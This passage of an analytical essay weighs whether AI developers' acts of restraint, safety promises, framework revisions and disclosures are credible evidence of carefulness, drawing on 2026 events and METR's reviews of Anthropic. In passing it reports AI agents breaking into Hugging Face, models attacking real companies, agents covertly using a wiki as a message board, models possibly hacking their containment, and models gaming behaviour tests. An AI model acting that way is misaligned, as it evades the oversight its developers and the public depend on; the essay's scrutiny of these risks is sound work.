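Anthropic's conflict with the US military is the most expensive case. Patell and Guest mention that the Pentagon had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government wouldn't accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then said he was ending Anthropic's contract and would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* explains that this designation bars a company's technology from the military's entire supply chain, including subcontractors. The government had used the designation against foreign companies such as Huawei, but never against an American one.

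Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. So a rival gained the business, and the military still got a frontier model.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

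This refusal is good evidence, partly because nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. The government that punished the company has publicly confirmed the refusal. The consequences for Anthropic have also lasted for months. Anthropic probably didn't foresee such a severe penalty, so the refusal alone can't show that it was prepared to accept one. But Anthropic could have backed down once the penalty was clear, and it went to court instead.

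The refusal may also have had commercial benefits. Some customers and engineers prefer a company that stands up to the military, and an employer might give up one contract to keep researchers who are hard to replace. Still, it is hard to believe that a company with no principles on the matter would have chosen exclusion from the whole military supply chain.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A patient who worries that a developer could change her chatbot overnight has a similar concern. Anthropic's refusal might reassure her about the company's principles, but the Pentagon learned from it that a developer with principles might not do what a customer wants.

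### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the whole industry to restrain itself, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of models could do. Amodei feared a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he thought an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

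He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

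Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is true, supporting a slowdown is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless developer could also support it while giving up little.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that four leading US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns xAI), endorsed a possible pause. None bound itself to slow down. A company risks little by offering to stop if everyone else stops when the others probably won't, and most observers didn't expect Chinese developers to join. The offer still has some value. If the companies had been racing only because each feared the others, they would need to say so before they could agree on anything, and a company that later refused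 a workable agreement would look worse for having asked for one.

Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily:

- It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that this moved the start from November to January.
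- After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve its successors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this waiting period as experimental.
- It would move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

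The six-week delay is the largest sacrifice. Lotz quotes Amodei's argument that it is "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No security incident had prompted it, which makes it better evidence than a pause after an escape. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and to protect its weights from theft. Any company would want to protect such a valuable asset, so part of the delay was an ordinary investment.

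Outsiders also can't see whether a company has started a training run. The evaluators inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the delay, and cryptographic proofs that chips are busy serving existing models could one day let anyone confirm it. In the meantime, Anthropic can shorten or abandon the waiting period whenever it likes. Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time.

A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a similar post, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Deutscher reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step to Anthropic's with its next flagship model. Delaying therefore put each company at rather less of a disadvantage, since a rival that is also waiting can't pull ahead. Amodei may have been hoping for this.

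### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics of the September essay noticed its timing. Anthropic was about to go public, and Olson reports that it was seeking $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, notes that Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on 19 November.

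A call to slow down wouldn't obviously help a company sell shares. Markets around the world fell on the Monday after the four developers endorsed a pause, and much of Anthropic's value depended on investors' hopes for fast growth. But the warning was compatible with the sales pitch, because both implied that AI was about to become extremely powerful. Anthropic could therefore warn of danger without losing much, and might even have benefited. It is harder to say the same of its decision to delay its next model. The delay became public less than two weeks after the listing and meant that the new shareholders would wait longer for the model.

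Another objection is that a slowdown would keep the leaders in front. Olson reports that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have made this point. It applies most strongly to an agreement that lets every company advance at the same reduced rate, because whoever is ahead at signing would stay ahead. Restrictions might also cover the cheap Chinese models that many US businesses use, which would remove some of the leaders' competition. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long term.

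Supporters of a slowdown can accept all this. Companies won't sign an agreement that would make them fall behind, so any agreement they do sign will look convenient for them. A policy can also be right even if its proposer profits from it. Doctors' associations, for example, support restrictions on who may practise medicine, which raise doctors' incomes but also keep out some dangerous people. Because of the objection, the public shouldn't treat the call for a slowdown as proof of good character, but a slowdown could still be the right policy.

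Sacks calls the push for regulation an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself. Anthropic answers that it tries to write proposals that slow the largest developers and favour smaller ones. The November essay gives this answer some support. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both ideas. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the law shouldn't shield a company from liability. These positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and more lawsuits, although holding them does the company no harm until Congress acts.

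Karpf instead asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and concludes that we should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Better evidence that Amodei's concern is genuine wouldn't resolve this objection, because a well-meaning chief executive can still be wrong about how much caution is enough. Mowshowitz, who is friendlier to Anthropic, thinks even its best practices are badly inadequate.

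Some of the evidence against the developers also involved sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in the week of Amodei's September essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon gave up a job to say this, whereas the developers gave up almost nothing by endorsing a pause.

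### Do mixed motives cancel the evidence?

Nearly every case of restraint discussed here has a self-interested explanation as well as a creditable one. Amodei hopes restraint will serve developers' interests. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to make responsible behaviour attractive to recruits and customers so that other companies copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. If this works, developers will behave more safely, but their behaviour will reveal less about their character, because careless developers will have the same commercial reasons for restraint.

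A developer's restraint might benefit the public even if its motives are commercial, as long as those motives last. Baier's shopkeeper, who keeps poison off the shelves to protect his profits, still sells safe food. The public needs to know about a developer's character mainly because caution may stop being profitable.

Mixed motives usually weaken the evidence without cancelling it. How much they weaken it depends on how likely each kind of developer was to hold back:

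odds after = odds before × (chance that a careful developer holds back ÷ chance that a careless one does)

A developer's restraint is evidence that it is careful only if careful developers are more likely than careless ones to hold back in the same situation. Suppose we start with even odds that a developer is careful. If careful developers hold back 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, an act of restraint triples the odds, raising our confidence from 50% to 75%. If a commercial reason makes careless developers hold back 60% of the time instead, the same act raises our confidence only to 60%.

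Several weak signals can add up. Four independent acts that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise our confidence from 50% to about 84%. But the acts have to be independent, just as the failures of a model and its filter do in a safety case. If a share offering explains all four, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

A developer's failure to hold back when it would have been easy is often more informative than restraint. Using the same figures, where careful developers hold back 90% of the time and others 60%, going ahead lowers our confidence that a developer is careful from 50% to 20%. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 without the extra training to accept that some tasks can't be done may be an example, since a version with that training already existed. The choice may have looked harmless at the time, but it should be considered along with the Pentagon dispute.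 Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points", and Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

The best evidence therefore comes from decisions where safety and profit clearly conflicted, and where someone other than the developer can confirm what happened. The Pentagon dispute comes closest, but it was about weapons and surveillance. A patient who asks a chatbot about her epilepsy medicine needs to know whether its developer would lose customers to keep her safe. She would learn more if the developer had stopped its chatbot from answering questions about doses until the answers were good enough, while its rivals' chatbots kept answering them.

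## Do developers keep their promises and disclose what matters?

Developers seldom have to choose in public between safety and a large amount of money, but they often make promises. Promises are easier to judge than motives because outsiders can compare them with what the developer later did, provided it discloses enough. Since 2023, AI developers have made promises to governments and promises about spending, and have published detailed safety policies that they later rewrote.

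### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple signed up in 2024. They promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the companies had done to keep these promises by the end of 2024.

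Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. Two of the researchers scored all 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 76% of these and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

| Score | Companies |
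|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. No company met all three of the commitment's indicators, so even if the other five had each met two, the average would have been under 21%.

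Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but half of them got those points only because they didn't make such models.

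The scores don't show whether a company kept its promises. A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because the companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company might have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. A company could also earn a point while breaking a promise, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, and they ignored leaks and press reports. They also couldn't tell which steps the companies would have taken anyway. For instance, every company reported what its model could do, which also serves as advertising.

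### Promises with dates and numbers

Some of the White House commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as fulfilling them. When a promise includes a date or a number, there is less room to dispute whether it was kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Four more companies later made the same promise. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025. xAI's was only a draft, which the company said it would finish within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final version in August.

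The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This was the most important promise and the hardest to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them later.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In May 2024, both leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people who knew about the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

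OpenAI didn't publish figures that could show whether it was keeping its promise, and because the promise ran over four years, it could say it still had time. None of this affected its first place in the White House study, which covered the same year. The company does devote a lot of computing power to some kinds of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. But that computing power goes to monitoring OpenAI's current models, not to the research it promised.

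Developers have also released models without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models in the world, on 25 March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied this. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report six weeks later.

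The excuses may be reasonable, but if a developer promises a safety report for every major release and also decides which releases are major, it can keep the promise without publishing anything. The label makes little difference to users. A patient who asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about her epilepsy medicine in its first week was using the same model whether or not Google called it experimental.

### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

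Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards before going further. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fell behind.

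Anthropic keeps a public log of every revision (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe. It deserves credit for reporting lapses that outsiders would probably never have noticed, but it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

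In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. That same month, it put the safeguards for such models into effect for the first time.

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a trial ended, stronger models were available.
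- Governments had done less than it had hoped. Anthropic had expected that its thresholds would help persuade them to act.
- It might be impossible for one company to provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision also reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

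Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a *risk report*, an argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

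A limited version of the pause survives. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* explains that it applies only if Anthropic's leaders judge that two conditions hold at once. According to TIME, the conditions are that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, as any company is.

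Some of the changes increased oversight. Later that month, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request outside reviews of the risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet, and Anthropic issued three more versions within about three months.

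### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would not continue developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it changed the rule, so that it would stop developing a model with critical abilities only until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also allowed itself to relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without similar protections, as long as it announced the change and judged that this wouldn't significantly increase the overall risk.

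In August 2026, as its model Astra approached the critical level for hacking, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model had reached that level, the first to do so, and described the stronger safeguards it would need. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had followed its rule about critical abilities, since it had specified the safeguards, but it had both written the standard and judged whether it met it.

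It isn't clear from outside who judged the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal and was still working on the rules.

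Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, never made such a firm promise. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it said it would pause the work or take extra precautions if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of certain models.

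All three developers' frameworks now depend at least partly on what their rivals do. Yet developers paused more in 2026 than they had when their promises were stronger. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. Anthropic delayed its next model, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The public can now see what developers choose to do, but it has fewer rules to hold them to.

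### Is a changed promise a broken one?

Whether Anthropic broke a promise in February 2026 depends on whether its framework was more like a promise or a policy it could change by giving notice. If you promise to lend a friend your car on Saturday, then tell her on Thursday that you've changed your mind, you have been open with her but have still broken your promise, because only she could release you from it. A shop that puts up a notice of new opening hours hasn't broken a promise to anyone.

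Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a "living document". But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause in some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He added that they had said this while denying that Anthropic had made any similar promise not to advance the state of the art. If he is right, Anthropic made him a promise, regardless of what the document said about revisions.

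A company can't ask the whole public to release it from a promise. The closest substitute might be to publish a proposed change early, let people object, and respond to their objections. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

The reasons for a change also matter. It is easier to excuse a developer that learned something it couldn't have known when it made the promise. Anthropic's discovery that its thresholds were hard to measure partly fits that description, but competition was foreseeable. Anthropic would hardly have needed a promise to pause if every developer had stopped together. The promise was valuable mainly because it seemed to cover the situation where rivals were moving ahead, which was always going to be when it was hardest to keep.

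Anthropic may still have been right to change the policy. If pausing alone would have put more careless developers in the lead, a company that cared about the outcome should perhaps have broken its promise and apologised. But even if the decision was right, it made Anthropic's newer undertakings, such as its 14-day wait before using a new model in research, weaker evidence of how it will behave. Imbrie and colleagues counted public commitments as costly signals because breaking them damages a company's reputation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely now think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have stopped believing any laboratory's safety promises.

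Openness still has value because people can stop relying on a promise once they know it has changed. If a developer quietly ignored its own policy, they would keep relying on a promise it no longer kept. The way Anthropic revised its framework therefore counts in favour of its honesty, but the revision itself makes its future behaviour harder to predict. A developer's framework is best read as a description of what it intends now, which may differ from what it does in a year's time.

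### Scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced mainly by researchers at Stanford, measures how much developers reveal about their foundation models, which are general models that people can adapt for many uses. Nearly all frontier models are foundation models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the method, in which researchers list 100 pieces of information that a developer could publish and give one point for each that it publishes in enough detail. About a third of these concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the developer tested them. The rest concern what happens after release, such as the rules for users and the effects on society.

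| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was partly an effect of the new method. In 2023 the researchers had to find the information themselves, but for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) they asked 19 developers for reports and received 14. The developers did also reveal more. On average, they made information public for the first time on about 17 of the 100 points, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Developers seem to have been withholding a good deal that they were willing to publish when asked.

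The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them stricter, so a developer could have lost points while publishing as much as before. They also added some secretive companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. But these changes don't explain everything. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used, and in 2025 it didn't. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost 5 and Amazon 2. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the two most open in 2023 and the two least open in 2025. Anthropic, which has campaigned for transparency laws, was one of six companies that didn't submit a report that year.

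IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies and doesn't compete at the frontier. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

In theory, competition should push developers to disclose more. Economists showed in the early 1980s that if companies can prove what they say at no cost, and customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent, nearly every company will disclose. The company with the best results publishes them, then the second best has to publish to avoid looking like the worst, and so on. In AI the argument fails because disclosure can help rivals and thieves, and because few customers know what a developer could have published,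 so they don't notice what's missing.

The index also counts every indicator equally. A developer gets the same credit for disclosing its energy use as for explaining how it tested for risks, so the total doesn't show whether it disclosed what a particular person needs to know. One of the individual results may be more useful to the patient. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in a chatbot's training data, a good score is weak evidence of how well it will answer hers.

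### Reports that reveal too little or too much

O'Neill argued in 2002 that even extensive transparency can fail. In *Trust and Transparency*, a later lecture in the same series as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, she held that deception, rather than secrecy, is what undermines trust. We trust our doctors with secrets, and we may trust people who tell us little about themselves. Publishing more doesn't stop people from deceiving us. It can make things worse, because readers can't sort through so much material and because people who know that everything they write will be public may write more evasively. She wants people to be able to check what others tell them, and for that they need information they can understand and assess.

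AI developers now publish a great deal, sometimes hundreds of pages about a single model. Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Ball, who grades companies' documentation, reads this as an admission that a long document isn't necessarily a complete one.

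A developer can mislead people by choosing what to publish, without writing anything false. Suppose a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in every 1,000 about doses, and its developer tests it on 20 different sets of 1,000 questions. The chance that any one set produces no dangerous answers is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

so about seven of the 20 sets will probably be clean. If the developer reports only those seven, readers will see 7,000 questions without a failure. By the rule that n clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/n, they would conclude that the chatbot fails less than once in 2,300 answers, which is less than half its true rate. Every figure in the report would be accurate.

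If a developer publishes a list of its tests before running them, readers can see which results are missing. Medical journals require this of drug trials for the same reason. But someone outside the developer also has to know that the list is complete.

O'Neill also complains that people can't use the information they receive. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask who each disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. Security teams can use a report on how criminals have misused a chatbot, while the patient might need a single page that gives the chatbot's failure rate on questions about doses, the version tested and who tested it. Long reports can still help her, but she depends on journalists, doctors and researchers to read them and tell her what matters.

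### Models that only the developer uses

Most promises and disclosures concern models that developers release. But a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, warned about such models at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Chan as saying that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and reports his view that developers often haven't put internal safeguards in place. He thought this might have been a factor in some of the year's incidents, but didn't say which. He also suspected that the tests developers publish don't reflect how they use their models.

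Chan had published a paper the day before on the risk that AI could rapidly speed up its own development, with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. So this criticism comes from someone with access to the industry. Gioino adds that both companies have acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that when its models attacked real companies, they lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions.

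Testers can have a good reason to switch off a safeguard. To learn how well a model can hack, they have to stop it from refusing, but they can keep monitoring it.

Internal use of a model matters to the public even if the model never escapes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research among the most sensitive uses. An unreleased model might therefore help train the patient's chatbot and then help test whether the chatbot is safe. A flaw in the unreleased model could affect both the chatbot and the test meant to find the flaw.

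*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers describe what they use AI models for internally, especially in important decisions such as whether to start a training run or release a product. It also suggests that they explain what prevents a model from doing harm, and warns that this argument gets weaker as models become better at hacking, because they may find flaws in the systems meant to contain them.

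Developers have begun to disclose some of their internal safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the unreleased Model 2 and describes how the company reviews models before using them internally and monitors them afterwards. In November, OpenAI published an account of how it contains models during research and monitors them in internal use. Outsiders mostly can't confirm these accounts, although METR has compared some of Anthropic's public statements with private evidence.

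The White House commitments didn't address this gap. The companies promised to make products safe before releasing them to the public, so a developer could have kept that promise while its unreleased models broke into other companies' systems.

### What would a perfect record prove?

Suppose a developer had made 30 promises and kept them all. A developer that broke one promise in ten would have only about a 4% chance of doing this, so we could be fairly confident that this one breaks fewer than one in ten. But that applies to the next promise only if it is about as hard to keep as the last 30. Publishing a report on time costs little, while stopping a profitable model could cost billions. Thirty reports published on time would therefore be very weak evidence that the developer would keep a promise to stop a profitable model.

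Technical guarantees leave some questions that only the developer can answer, such as what it did during training and whether it reported every test. If a developer had a long record of keeping its promises even when doing so went against its own interests, the public would have some reason to believe its answers.

A perfect record of keeping promises and disclosing risks would be weaker evidence of a developer's ability than of its honesty. A company can keep a promise to run certain tests even if the tests are poor, and it can disclose only what it knows. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An honest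 developer could therefore publish all its evidence and still be wrong about the danger.

Developers who have kept their promises and disclosed what matters could also stop doing so. On disclosure, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* warns that companies could withdraw voluntary reports as models become more powerful unless the law requires them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require some of these reports.

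By December 2026 no frontier developer had a near-perfect record. The leading developers had documented steps towards most of their 2023 commitments, and they published far more about their models' dangerous abilities than they had three years earlier. But they had weakened or qualified their promises about when they would stop, which were the hardest to keep, before outsiders could see whether they would keep them. On present evidence, the public has more reason to believe what these companies say they have done than what they say they will do when it becomes difficult.

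## Who can check what a developer says?

The public often learns what happened inside an AI company months late. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. Members of the public can't inspect a company's records themselves, so they need someone to do it for them. To be useful, such a checker needs five things:

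- *Expertise*, to recognise when a test result is misleading.
- *Access*, to see the models, records and staff behind a company's claims.
- *Independence*, so that it loses nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
- *Freedom to publish*, so that the public hears the conclusion and the reasons for it.
- *Power to act*, so that somebody fixes the problem.

A checker can have most of these and still be of little use. An accountant who has read all of a company's books can't help investors if the company can suppress the audit.

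### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

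Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses them. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help criminals or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who tell the public what they conclude.

METR had published its own approach the day before, which allows it to tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material.

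Developers had more control over some of METR's earlier work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. Any company could have left silently, and METR would have treated it as if it had never taken part, according to a summary of the exercise, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026).

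| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, published in May | Shared models and company information | Redact claims or leave silently, but not approve the final report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto the review |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace, 5 November | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |
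| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Almost everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | Redact sensitive findings, but not veto conclusions |

### Low risk, weak evidence

Anthropic's 186-page August risk report raised the company's estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed for eleven months.

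In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of that section. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

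Their reasoning matters more than their agreement, because an argument based on what a model can't do gets weaker as models become more capable. They also weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this one is safe.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from a document that Anthropic had written, so they might have missed anything it left out.

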